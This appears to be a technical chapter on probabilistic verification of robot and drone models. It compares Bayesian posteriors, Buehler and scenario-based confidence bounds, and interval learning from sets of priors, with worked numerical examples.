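Polgreen and colleagues call C the confidence, but in the terms used here it is a posterior probability. If the system has a choice of actions, they require the specification to hold for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

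They also describe the integral as the product of the probabilities that each parameter lies in its own feasible range. This is correct only if the feasible set is a box, and the robot's feasible set has a curved edge. In practice, they draw many parameter values from the posterior and compute the fraction that falls in the feasible set, which works for any shape.

For larger models, the first step needs a parametric model checker, a program that solves a Markov model with symbols in place of numbers. The robot in Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, can try again after a failed pick. If positioning succeeds with probability 0.9, picking fails with probability x₁, and the robot then retries with probability x₂, the mission succeeds with probability

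0.9(1 − x₁) / (1 − 0.9x₁x₂).

A requirement of 0.8 therefore holds whenever x₁ is at most 0.1/(0.9 − 0.72x₂). A robot that never retries can fail up to 11% of its picks and still meet it, and one that always retries can fail up to 56%.

When there is no convenient formula, the software can divide the parameter space into boxes and check each one. This can be fast. In *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), most of the benchmark checks finished within a second. Some boxes may remain undecided. Molyneux, Wijesuriya and Abate (2020), in *Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks*, stop dividing when the undecided boxes fill less than a chosen share of the parameter space. But even a small group of boxes can hold a lot of posterior probability if the data make their parameter values likely, so a safety claim should count undecided boxes as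 failures.

### Fifty clean trials of each part

Suppose engineers test positioning and picking 50 times each, and the robot never fails. With uniform priors, each success probability θ has the posterior Beta(51, 1), which has density 51θ⁵⁰, so the probability that θ is below x is x⁵¹.

Let t be the required success probability. The product θ₁θ₂ falls below t in two cases. Either θ₁ is itself below t, which has probability t⁵¹, or θ₁ is above t and θ₂ is below t/θ₁. The second case has probability

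∫ from t to 1 of 51θ₁⁵⁰ · (t/θ₁)⁵¹ dθ₁ = 51t⁵¹ · ∫ from t to 1 of dθ₁/θ₁ = −51t⁵¹ ln t.

Adding the two cases and subtracting from 1 gives

Pr[ θ₁θ₂ ≥ t | D ] = 1 − t⁵¹(1 − 51 ln t).

For t = 0.9, t⁵¹ is 0.00464 and the bracketed factor is 6.37, so the requirement holds with posterior probability 0.970. The 95% credible lower bound is the value of t at which the formula gives 0.95, which is about 0.911.

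C, the posterior probability that the requirement holds, differs from the probability that the next mission succeeds, which is (51/52)² = 0.962. The two are close here, but after five clean trials of each part, the next mission would succeed with probability 73%, while the requirement would hold with probability 13%. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, 2015) gives a more general formula that covers both, integrating a satisfaction function f(θ) against the posterior. The integral is C if f is 1 where the requirement holds and 0 elsewhere, and it is the average success probability if f is the chance that a single run succeeds.

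### A confidence bound for the whole mission

A frequentist engineer could compute a lower confidence limit for each part and multiply the two. By the union bound, 97.5% confidence in each limit gives at least 95% confidence in the product. Each limit is the success probability at which 50 clean trials would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, which is 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929, so the product is 0.863.

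Since the Bayesian bound is 0.911, it is tempting to attribute the improvement to the prior. But a confidence bound for the mission as a whole is higher than either. The probability of the clean record is

θ₁⁵⁰ · θ₂⁵⁰ = (θ₁θ₂)⁵⁰,

which depends only on the mission's success probability. It equals 5% when that probability is 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942. A robot with a lower success probability would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 0.942 is a valid 95% lower bound, provided that the engineer reports suitably lower bounds for records with failures.

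Like the corridor's interval model, the multiplied limits lose precision because they allow for the worst case in both parts at once. If both success probabilities were 0.929, the probability of both records having no failures would be only 0.0625%.

The bound of 0.942 is a Buehler limit, named after the statistician who introduced the method in 1957. Before the tests, the engineer ranks all possible results from best to worst. The limit is the lowest system reliability for which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability above δ. In *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, Li (2026) proves that when every test succeeds, the limit for components in series is δ^(1/m), where m is the smallest number of tests on any component.

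Li's 90% limit keeps its advantage over multiplied limits when some tests fail. For two components with six and eight tests, all successful, Li's limit is 0.681, compared with 0.417 from multiplied limits. With four successes out of six and seven out of eight, Li's limit is 0.315, compared with 0.144.

For more complicated records, a computer must search for the lowest reliability, and a search that stops too early returns a bound that is too high. In Li's example, a search that stopped at component reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.85 would return 0.7225 instead of 0.681. If the true reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, the coverage would then be at most 88.7% instead of the guaranteed 90%. Li's algorithm avoids this by returning a value that is provably no higher than the true minimum, even if the engineer stops it early.

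All the bounds so far assume that the parts fail independently during a mission. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, bound the failure probability by ln(1/δ)/N_min, where N_min is the smallest total number of failure-free tests on any set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. Each of the robot's parts is such a set by itself, so N_min is 50 and the mission succeeds with probability at least 0.940. According to Adelard's *Research papers*, which summarises their earlier work, the method doesn't assume that components fail independently. The bound holds for the robot without independence because a mission's failure probability is at most the sum of its parts' failure probabilities, however the failures are related. Dropping the assumption lowers the bound on the probability of success by only 0.002.

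### The prior on the mission

The Bayesian bound is lower than 0.942 because of its prior. Uniform priors on the two parts together imply a pessimistic prior on the mission. Under these priors, each part succeeds with an average probability of 1/2, so the mission succeeds with an average probability of 1/4. The prior probability that the mission meets the requirement is 1 − 0.9(1 − ln 0.9), or about 0.5%. A uniform prior on the mission's success probability would give 10%.

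This gets worse with more parts. For ten parts, the prior mean is 1/2¹⁰, less than one in a thousand. After 50 clean trials of every part, the posterior probability that the mission meets the requirement is only 4.7%.

Even the model's level of detail affects the posterior probability. Suppose an engineer models picking as three actions, reaching, gripping and detaching, and gives each a uniform prior. The same 50 clean picks now count as 50 clean trials of each action, but the probability that the robot meets the requirement falls from 97% to 78%.

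For systems with backups, the error goes the other way and is more dangerous. If a system fails only when all ten of its redundant components fail, uniform priors imply an average failure probability of less than one in a thousand before anyone has tested anything. (This also assumes that the components fail independently.)

An engineer can make the prior on a two-part mission uniform by giving each part's θ a prior density proportional to 1/√(−ln θ), which has a mean of about 0.71. Then −ln θ has a gamma distribution with shape 1/2, and the sum of two independent such variables has an exponential distribution, as does −ln of a uniform variable. After 50 clean trials of each part, the posterior probability that the requirement holds is 1 − 0.9⁵¹, or 99.5%, and the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/51) = 0.943.

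The table compares the four 95% lower bounds on mission success after 50 clean trials of every part. The last column gives the number of clean trials each part of a two-part mission would need to support a success probability of 0.9.

| Method | Two parts | Ten parts | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidence limits, multiplied | 0.863 | 0.347 | 71 |
| Posterior, uniform prior on each part | 0.911 | 0.735 | 45 |
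| Confidence limit for the mission | 0.942 | 0.942 | 29 |
| Posterior, uniform prior on the mission | 0.943 | 0.943 | 28 |

The two methods differ by only 0.001 when both treat the mission as a whole, so in this example nearly all of the apparent Bayesian advantage over 0.863 comes from how the engineer combines the parts. A uniform prior on the mission is also only a convention, as it was for the autonomous vehicles, but it is at least a prior on the quantity in the contract.

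### Choosing the next trial

Suppose the engineers have tested positioning 50 times but picking only 10 times, again without a failure. With uniform priors on the parts, the probability that the robot meets the requirement is 60%. Ten more clean trials of picking would raise it to 82%, but ten more of positioning would raise it to only 62%.

Polgreen and colleagues automate this choice. For each state and action, they add the expected outcome of one more trial to the counts and compute the posterior probability C_pred that would result. The predicted gain is

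|0.5 − C_pred| − |0.5 − C|,

so they favour actions that should bring the verdict closer to a clear yes or no. Because the gain from each action depends on the data already collected, finding the best plan is intractable. They therefore compare only policies that always take the same action in the same state, run the best one, update the posterior and repeat.

The gain is a rule of thumb, because the posterior probability after a trial, averaged over the trial's possible outcomes, always equals the probability before it. C_pred can differ from C only because it is computed by adding fractions of a success and a failure to the counts, which no real trial can do.

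They tested the method on simulated versions of a small model whose requirement holds when an unknown parameter lies between 0.369 and 0.75, the feasible set. They measured the mean squared difference between C and the truth, which is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. Their method had a lower error than choosing a policy at random or choosing each action at random, except when the parameter was close to the edge of the feasible set.

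At exactly 0.369, the edge of the feasible set, about half of the posterior lies on each side, so C tends to stay near one half regardless of the amount of data. At 0.4, just inside the set, the error was larger with runs of ten transitions than with runs of two. More data make the posterior narrower, so a small error in its position can put most of it on the wrong side of the edge. A robot that only just meets its requirement will therefore need a great deal of testing to show that it does.

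They also ran the method on models with up to 1,000 states and found that the number of actions limits how far it scales. The method can handle parameters that several transitions share, as with the Mars rover's two radio channels. In that example, the data record whether a message arrived but not which channel carried it, so the method samples the missing counts.

### Verification with confidence intervals

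Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, use confidence intervals instead of a prior. They compute an interval for each parameter, obtain a formula for the system property from a parametric model checker, and combine the two into an interval for the property. The requirement is satisfied if every value in that interval meets it, and violated if none does. Otherwise the engineer needs more tests. One of their examples is the robot's problem in another setting, where the probability that two web services both work must be at least 0.9, at 95% confidence.

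The VERACITY tool divides the testing budget among the components in rounds. A component gets a larger share if the property is sensitive to it, and that share covers more tests if each test costs less. The tool gives more weight to requirements whose required value is near the middle of a wide interval. For a system that monitors patients at home through three outside services, VERACITY confirmed three requirements at a cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 when every component received the same budget. In 33 randomly generated versions of this problem, VERACITY cost less than equal budgets in about 70% of cases at 90% confidence and about 85% at 99%.

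Despite these savings, VERACITY's guarantee has a gap. It recomputes its intervals at the full confidence level in every round and stops as soon as they settle the question. With a budget of 5,000 per round, the 55,000 units correspond to 11 rounds. This repeated checking can push the error rate above δ, as with the robot model learned as intervals. A confidence sequence for each component would prevent this. VERACITY also loses precision in the same way as the multiplied limits, because it builds the system interval from separate component intervals.

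In the Bayesian method, the engineer can choose each trial after seeing the earlier results and stop at any time, because the posterior depends on the outcomes and not on the plan for collecting them. But the posterior doesn't limit how often the method would wrongly approve a robot that misses the requirement, so a regulator who needs such a limit has to calculate it separately. Under the rule "approve after 50 clean trials of each part", at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of robots below the requirement would pass.

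### Using what is known about whole missions

Few experts can give a prior for the probability that a robot retries after a failed pick, but an operator may well remember how often earlier missions succeeded. Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, converts this kind of knowledge into priors on the transition probabilities. A separate Bayesian update can later combine these priors with data from the robot to compute a posterior.

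Suppose an expert knows that about 80% of 200 earlier missions succeeded. EPIK represents this as a Beta(160, 40) distribution for the mission's success probability. It then tries different Beta priors for the unknown transition probabilities, draws samples from them, and uses the mission's formula to compute the distribution of success probability they imply. A genetic algorithm searches for the priors whose implied distribution is closest to the expert's in KL divergence. If the expert also knows the average mission time, the two targets can conflict, and the search returns a set of priors, each a different compromise between the targets.

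The resulting priors can also predict quantities that nobody has recorded. In one test, only the retry probability was unknown, and Gerasimou and Zhao calculated the correct mission time and energy use from assumed values. Over 30 runs, the mean estimates were within 0.004 of the correct values. When the targets were success and mission time, the total divergence was 0.08 with one unknown probability and about 0.27 with two or three. These results show that the search can reproduce what it was given, but they don't test whether an expert's memory of earlier missions is accurate.

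The 200 missions provide little information about the robot's individual decisions. Three of the priors that EPIK found for the retry probability each contain only about as much information as 10 to 14 direct observations. Mission success changes slowly with the retry probability, so even a precisely measured success rate is compatible with a wide range of retry probabilities.

When Gerasimou and Zhao gave EPIK contradictory information about success and mission time, no prior matched both, and the divergence stayed high. They recommend treating a persistently high divergence as a warning to consult the experts again.

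A good match can also be misleading, because different priors on the parts can imply the same prior on the mission. One engineer might be certain that positioning always works and have a uniform prior on picking, while another is certain that picking always works and has a uniform prior on positioning. Both have a uniform prior on the mission. After 50 clean trials of positioning and ten of picking, the first engineer's probability that the robot meets the requirement is 69%, and the second's is 99.5%.

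Gerasimou and Zhao treat all the matching priors as admissible and suggest choosing among them to suit the decision, for example the one that predicts the highest energy use. A safety engineer could report the lowest posterior probability that any of these priors gives, much as the conservative method for autonomous vehicles uses the worst prior that fits. The 200 missions must not also count as new data in the later update, since that would use the same evidence twice.

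### What the probability depends on

After 50 clean trials of each part, a deployer who accepts the uniform priors can say there is a 97% probability that this particular robot meets the requirement. The deployer needs to state the priors with the result, because a uniform prior on the mission gives 99.5% from the same trials.

The probability also depends on the form of the model. Haesaert and colleagues state the assumption that the true system is one of the models in the chosen family. Suppose the engineers test picking with the robot placed by hand in an ideal position, where it succeeds 99% of the time. From the positions it finds for itself, it succeeds only 88% of the time, so the mission can't succeed more often than that. If positioning also works 99% of the time, then as trials accumulate, the model's estimate of mission success will approach 98% and the posterior probability of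 meeting the requirement will move towards 1.

Testing complete missions would expose this error and take no more repetitions than testing each part. Running 29 missions without a failure supports a success probability of 0.9 at 95% confidence, and the table lists the same number of failure-free trials for each part. Testing the parts is useful when missions are expensive or dangerous, or when the engineers already have records for some of the parts.

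## A prior that the data contradict: intervals learned in a changing environment

The fruit-picking robot and its surroundings stayed the same throughout its tests, but real floors change. Suppose a robot slips 200 times in 10,000 steps, and then someone polishes the floor, raising the slip probability from 0.02 to 0.3. The old data now act as a strong but incorrect prior.

Suilen and colleagues designed robust anytime learning for such changes. The method computes a robust policy for the current interval MDP, collects more runs, updates the intervals and repeats. The engineer can stop at any point and use the latest policy. Like some of the PAC methods, the method assumes a known graph, but it derives its intervals from a set of priors rather than an error rate.

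### Updating a set of priors

Each transition has an interval of prior means, from l to u, and an interval of prior strengths, from n_min to n_max. A strength is the number of imagined observations behind the mean. Every pair of a mean m and a strength n gives one ordinary prior. After k occurrences in N trials, its posterior mean is (nm + k)/(n + N). The new interval runs from the lowest of these posterior means to the highest:

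new lower limit = (n·l + k)/(n + N), where n = n_max if k/N ≥ l, and n_min if k/N < l

new upper limit = (n·u + k)/(n + N), where n = n_max if k/N ≤ u, and n_min if k/N > u.

Both strengths then grow by N. If the observed frequency k/N lies outside the interval of prior means, there is a prior-data conflict.

Suppose an engineer believes that the slip probability is between 0.01 and 0.05, with a strength of 100 to 200, and the robot then slips 30 times in 100 steps. The observed frequency of 0.30 is consistent with the lower limit, so the update uses the higher strength and raises that limit to (2 + 30)/300 = 0.107. The frequency conflicts with the upper limit, so the update uses the lower strength and raises that limit to (5 + 30)/200 = 0.175. The interval widens from 0.040 to 0.068 because the weaker priors in the set move further towards the data than the stronger ones.

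The new interval still excludes the observed frequency of 0.3. Even the weakest prior in the set has the same weight as the 100 real observations, so the estimate falls halfway between the prior's 0.05 and the observed 0.3, at 0.175. This is the interval's worst case, and it gives a failure probability of 62% in the five-step corridor, but if the true slip probability is 0.3, the robot fails in 83% of runs.

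The lower strength therefore matters a great deal. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) suggests setting it to 1 or 2, and setting the higher strength to the number of agreeing observations that should halve the interval's width. With a lower strength of 1, the upper limit in the example would have been 0.298.

### A flaw in the printed rule

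The rule above treats each outcome separately. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses this form for an underwater robot. Suilen and colleagues publish a different version, in which a conflict at any one outcome of an action switches the limits of all that action's outcomes to the lower strength.

This makes a large difference when an action has two outcomes. If slipping has the prior interval 0.01 to 0.05, not slipping has 0.95 to 0.99. The 70 steps without a slip are too few for the lower limit of 0.95. Because of this conflict, the lower limit for slipping also switches to strength 100 and becomes 0.155. The new interval is 0.155 to 0.175, half as wide as the prior interval. Three slips in 100 steps would have agreed fully with the prior but left a wider interval, 0.017 to 0.043.

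With two outcomes, the printed rule never widens an interval, and it narrows it most when the data are surprising. Suilen and colleagues state a theorem that a conflict increases the sum of the upper limits, but one inequality in the proof is reversed. When the outcomes share the same strengths, the new sum is a weighted average of the old sum and 1, so it can't grow. The separate rule is the better choice for an engineer who wants the intervals to react to conflict.

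### Why one prior is not enough

A single Beta or Dirichlet prior is averaged with the data, which hides any conflict between them. In an example by Walter and colleagues, an engineer expects a component to work with probability 0.75 and gives this belief a strength of 8. If 12 of 16 tested components work, the posterior mean stays at 0.75. If none works, it drops to 0.25. In both cases the standard deviation falls from 0.144 to 0.087, so the engineer becomes just as certain when the data contradict the belief as when they confirm it.

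With means from 0.7 to 0.8 and strengths from 1 to 8, the first result gives the interval 0.733 to 0.767 and the second gives 0.041 to 0.267, which is almost seven times as wide.

Both the prior mean and the prior strength have to vary for the intervals to widen when the data contradict the prior. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* uses a simplified rule with one fixed strength n, so the width shrinks by the factor n/(n + N) whatever the data. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) illustrates the same problem with a set of posteriors that moves towards the surprising data but stays about as wide as the set of priors.

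### After the floor changes

Sets of priors can also become too rigid. On the floor from the start of this section, 10,000 steps with 200 slips narrow the interval from between 0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.0198 and 0.0206, and raise the strengths to 10,100 and 10,200. The two strengths are now nearly equal, so conflicting data barely change the interval's width. If the robot then slips 30 times in its first 100 steps on the polished floor, the interval becomes 0.0225 to 0.0233.

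Suilen and colleagues modify their method slightly for changing environments. One way to achieve the same effect is to cap the strengths. With caps of 100 and 200, the same 100 steps move the interval to between 0.113 and 0.160. After 500 steps with 30% slips, the interval is 0.263 to 0.291, whereas without the caps its upper limit would still be only 0.034.

The cap makes the method gradually forget good data as well as outdated data. On a floor that never changes, the estimates therefore keep fluctuating with chance variation in recent data and no longer converge to the true probability. An engineer has to choose the cap according to how quickly the environment is likely to change, which is another judgement that the data can't supply in advance.

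### How the method performed

Suilen and colleagues compared their intervals with Hoeffding-based PAC intervals, with point estimates (the mode of a Dirichlet posterior) and with intervals based on UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The six test problems were:

- a chain of 30 states, in which the best action advances with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start
- a small aircraft-collision problem
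- a slippery 10 × 10 grid with traps
- a choice among 99 actions with success probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99
- a betting game with six bets, in a favourable and an unfavourable version.

They measured how well each robust policy did in the true MDP, how far its predicted value was from its actual value, and how accurate the learned model was. On the grid, small changes in the prior strengths made little difference. *Certifiably Robust Policies* describes these intervals as tighter in experiments while remaining sound, although they aren't guaranteed to include the true MDP.

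UCRL2 is easy to beat in this comparison. For the grid, its formula gives a half-width above 1, so the intervals exclude nothing until the robot has tried each action in each state about 30,000 times (at an error rate of 0.05). Suilen and colleagues also give each transition the full L1 radius, which is twice the most a single probability can change. Their PAC intervals are a fairer standard, and a corrected version of the paper fixes the width formula.

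Their measure of model accuracy can also rate a narrow interval that misses the true probability above a wide one that contains it. It is the distance from the true probability to the farther end of each interval, averaged over transitions. If the true slip probability is 0.3, the interval 0.107 to 0.175 has an error of 0.193, while the interval 0 to 1 has an error of 0.7.

The experiments on changing dynamics switched the probabilities in the chain and lowered the chance of winning the betting game from 0.8 to 0.2, at points between 100 and 100,000. After the change, the best policy in the betting game was never to bet. The method adapted, but it needed some random actions during exploration, especially in the chain. An agent that tries only the actions that used to look best collects no evidence that another action has improved.

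*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to learn monitors that raise an alarm when the risk of a violation is high. The monitor receives only noisy observations and reports the highest risk that the learned intervals allow. In a test with two robots and about 1,000 states, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. The interval-based monitor almost always overstated it, which is the safer error.

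The exception was a snakes-and-ladders game in which the learner couldn't see all the state variables. There the interval-based monitor understated the risk substantially for some sequences, though for fewer than the monitor without intervals. Skurka and colleagues proved that the intervals converge to the true probabilities, but the proof assumes that the learner has the right states, and it gives no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

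### A worst case without a probability

Intervals can converge to the true probability and still fail to contain it at the intended rate. Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.5, and the engineer starts with an interval of almost 0 to 1 and a highest strength of 10. If all the data arrive in one batch of N samples, the interval's width is about 10/(N + 10), which shrinks roughly as 1/N. Random error in the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so the interval soon becomes narrower than the error it should allow for.

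| Samples | Width, 95% Hoeffding interval | Width, set of priors | Coverage, set of priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.091 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.0099 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.0010 | 7% |

The interval moves steadily closer to 0.5 but contains it less and less often. With the strong wrong prior from the slipping example and a true probability of 0.3, coverage never exceeds about 20%, whatever the batch size.

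These intervals aren't credible sets either, since their limits are posterior means rather than percentiles. In the slipping example, the upper limit of 0.175 is the mean of Beta(35, 165), the posterior from the most pessimistic prior in the set. Even under that posterior, the true value has a 48% probability of being above 0.175.

The result can also depend on how the engineer divides the data. If the 30 slips in 100 steps are followed by three in the next 100, two separate updates give 0.081 to 0.139, while one update with all 200 steps gives 0.088 to 0.127. An ordinary posterior would be the same either way. The results differ because the method keeps only the range of means and the range of strengths after each update, without recording which means belonged with which strengths.

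A policy's worst value over such intervals is therefore a calculation under stated assumptions, with no error rate or posterior probability attached. Results from the underwater robot, which has to find and turn a valve, illustrate this. Zhao and colleagues simulated 49 earlier missions and then computed intervals for seven transition probabilities. Six contained the true value. The seventh ran from 0.0014 to 0.0032, but the true probability was 0.001. (They estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure separately, with conservative Bayesian inference.)

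There are still good reasons to use the intervals to choose a policy. They start from whatever the engineer knows, become useful after few samples, always give a valid interval MDP to solve, and can follow a changing environment, which PAC intervals can't. To support a claim about that policy's safety, the engineer can test it afterwards on fresh runs and compute an ordinary confidence bound.

### Checking for conflict first

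Before relying on a posterior probability, a deployer can check whether the prior made the observed data plausible by calculating the prior probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the slipping example, the prior in the set most favourable to high counts has mean 0.05 and strength 100. It gives 30 or more slips in 100 steps a probability of about one in two million, so the deployer should find out why the prior was wrong before using any posterior based on it.

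The conflict condition in the update rule is too sensitive to serve as this test. A single trial has a frequency of either 0 or 1, so it conflicts with any prior interval that excludes both. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat conflict at the start of a mission as normal. In their simulated mission, the limits moved apart during the first 100 steps, partly because the robot hadn't yet found the valve panel, and moved closer together when it found the panel.

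Zhao and colleagues propose treating persistent conflict between the prior and the data as an alarm. If past missions suggest that the robot gets out of muddy water with probability 0.3 per step, and in a new mission the probability is 0.8, the intervals that depend on that probability will keep widening. Conflict in several parameters at once may mean that the robot has misidentified its own state. For example, if a sensor fails to detect muddy water, the robot classifies its state as normal searching, but it neither finds the panel nor registers low visibility. In the simulated mission, a robot in the search state leaves it with probability 0.22 per step, so it would stay there for 20 steps only 0.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe both kinds of alarm but leave further examples to later work.

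An alarm that runs throughout a mission makes many checks, so its threshold has to account for the added chance of a false alarm, as with repeated checks of a confidence interval. The alarm also can't detect a wrong prior for a transition that the robot never tries, and it will rarely go off if the prior is vague, because a vague prior is consistent with almost any data. Suppose the floor changes halfway through 1,000 steps, and the robot slips 10 times before the change and 150 times after it. A flat prior gives a 95% credible interval of about 0.14 to 0.18, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second. Comparing the two halves of the data would reveal the problem, but no test of the prior would.

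### When the true model has little prior weight

If the true model is drawn from the prior, a 95% credible set misses it 5% of the time on average. All of these misses could fall in one group of models with prior probability w, which would make the error rate in that group 0.05/w. This rate is at most 10% for a group with half the prior probability, but it can reach 100% for a group with 5%, so the credible set guarantees nothing for the models in that smaller group, even on average over the group.

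If the prior excludes the true value, more data make the posterior more certain of a wrong value, the permitted one closest to the truth. Suppose the engineer uses a uniform prior from 0 to 0.05 and the true slip probability is 0.3. After 30 slips in 100 steps, about 95% of the posterior lies between 0.044 and 0.05. After 300 slips in 1,000 steps, about 95% lies between 0.0494 and 0.05.

Putting some prior weight near the truth usually solves this problem when there are only a few unknowns, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. With more complicated unknowns, it may not be enough. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (Reiß and Schmidt-Hieber, 2018) studies the estimation of an unknown curve using a prior that generates only step functions. When the true curve is a suitable step function, credible intervals for its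 average height have the right frequentist coverage. When it is a sloping straight line, the posterior still approaches the line at the best possible rate, but the coverage of the credible sets falls to zero because the posterior corrects for bias by the wrong amount and the error is large compared with the width of the set.

A wrong likelihood, meaning a wrong assumption about how the data arise, is harder to overcome than a poor prior. It can make credible sets incorrect even in the limit of infinite data, as van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) point out in *Priors Matter*. They examined Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. These methods usually assume that the network's prediction errors are normally distributed, but statistical tests on 19 standard environments often rejected this assumption.

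Van der Vaart and colleagues also found that sharpening the posterior so that it understated the uncertainty improved the agents' performance. If the prior and likelihood were right, the unaltered posterior should have done best. Replacing the usual normal prior on the network's weights with a heavier-tailed one improved performance, but they found no simple replacement for the likelihood. Good performance is not evidence that the posterior probabilities are right, since the agents did better with probabilities that were deliberately wrong.

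## A drone flown in weather it has not met: guarantees over a distribution of environments

When someone polished the robot's floor, the old data became misleading because nothing in them showed the change. Weather changes too, but an engineer can collect many examples of it in advance. Suppose a drone carries parcels from one end of a valley to the other. Each day's wind determines how likely the drone is to drift off course in each part of the valley, so every day has its own transition model. The engineer has examined some days and wants a guarantee for a day that isn't among them.

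The usual model for this is the uncertain parametric MDP. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, parameters w (such as wind strength and direction), formulas that turn w into transition probabilities, and a distribution Q from which each day's w is drawn. Fixing w gives an ordinary MDP. Because the same w applies throughout the valley, the transition probabilities change together. An interval MDP loses this connection, so in its worst case the wind can push the drone left at one obstacle and right at the next.

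Engineers don't know Q, but they can sample from it by recording the weather on different days. Like the distribution of buildings for the corridor robot, Q describes real variation and isn't a prior. Guarantees from sampled days are confidence statements that hold whatever Q is. If an engineer instead simulates the days by giving every wind direction the same probability, Q is only a guess about the weather, much like a prior, and the guarantee covers only days drawn from that guessed distribution.

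### Days on which the drone can fly

Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, ask on what share of days the drone can meet its specification at all. In their example, the drone must reach the target area without hitting an obstacle, with a probability of at least 0.9. They call the share of suitable days the satisfaction probability:

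F = Pr[ some policy meets the specification in weather w ], for w drawn from Q.

For each sampled day, a solver finds the best policy for that day's weather and checks whether it is good enough. The operator may therefore choose a different policy each day after seeing the weather, or leave the drone on the ground if no policy is good enough. This suits a buyer who wants to know how many days a year the drone will be usable.

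The drone model has 900 random parameters and about 10,000 states. Sampling 5,000 days gives 99.99% confidence that the drone can meet the specification on at least 90.6% of days if all weather conditions are equally likely. If wind towards the north is twice as likely as wind in other directions, this lower bound drops to 77.0%.

The number of days needed for a given confidence doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has, because each day contributes only one yes or no to the statistics. The size of the model affects only how long the solver takes per day.

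### From sampled days to the next one

Now suppose the engineer has chosen a single policy and a required level, say a success probability of 0.7 on every day. The violation risk r is the share of days on which the policy misses that level. If the policy meets it on all N sampled days, the formula for fatality-free miles applies, with days in place of miles. With confidence 1 − δ,

r ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

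For 300 days and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.015. The engineer needs 459 days to lower it to 0.01. Also raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of days, to 917.

Engineers often don't know in advance which level the policy can meet. They can then set the level to the policy's worst success probability on the sampled days. The bound stays the same, even though every sampled day now passes by construction. Suppose more than a share ε of all days are worse than the worst sampled day. Then all N sampled days missed the worst share ε of the distribution, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ gives the formula above.

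This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, a general theory of optimisation with randomly sampled constraints. Each sampled day is a constraint, and the problem is to find the highest level that satisfies all of them. For the same kind of model, Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, also use the approach to find states that make a failure more likely, and *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) uses it to approximate the best achievable value across all parameters.

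If the specification is fixed and some sampled days fail it, Badings and colleagues count the failures. When k of N days fail, their lower bound t on the satisfaction probability solves

Pr[ at most k of N days fail, if each fails with probability 1 − t ] = δ/N.

With 20 failures in 100 days and δ = 0.1, t is 0.654. Dividing δ by N is more cautious than necessary here. With a specification fixed in advance, the number of failing days has an ordinary binomial distribution, so the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is valid with the whole of δ, and it gives about 0.74. With the drone's 5,000 days, the difference is less than one percentage point. (The formula replaces an incorrect one in an earlier version of the work, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*.)

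### One policy for all weather

A drone that can't measure the wind, or can't compute a new policy each morning, needs one policy that works in all weather. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the earlier guarantee ensures only that a policy exists for a new day. They look for a single policy with the highest worst-case success probability over the sampled days.

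The table gives the drone results for guarantees based on 200 sampled days, at 99.999% confidence. The measured risk is the share of newly drawn days on which the policy missed its guaranteed level. In the last column, a policy that needs to know the weather receives weather information from a different day.

| Policy | Guaranteed success | Risk bound | Measured risk, weather known | Measured risk, weather unknown |
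|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for each day's weather | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.749 |
| One policy for all weather | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.089 |
| One policy from merged intervals | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

The first row's bound is 1 − δ^(1/N) with N = 200. It holds as long as the operator knows the weather, but if the policy is given the wrong day's weather, it falls short of its guaranteed level on three days in four. The single policy doesn't use the weather, so its two measured risks differ only by chance. This policy guarantees a lower success probability and took almost 24 hours to compute, compared with 16 minutes for the first method.

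The single policy's risk bound is much higher because the same 200 days serve both to choose the policy and to certify it, so the policy may suit those days better than others. The bound therefore depends on how many sampled days would change the result if removed individually. In the first row, only the worst day would. The last row comes from an interval MDP that covers all the sampled models. Many of the days supply an end point for at least one interval, so the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

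### When each day's model is also uncertain

Both methods require the exact transition probabilities for every sampled day. Schnitzer and colleagues remove this requirement in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. In their setting, the engineer can only watch the drone fly on each sampled day and does not know w or the formulas that depend on it.

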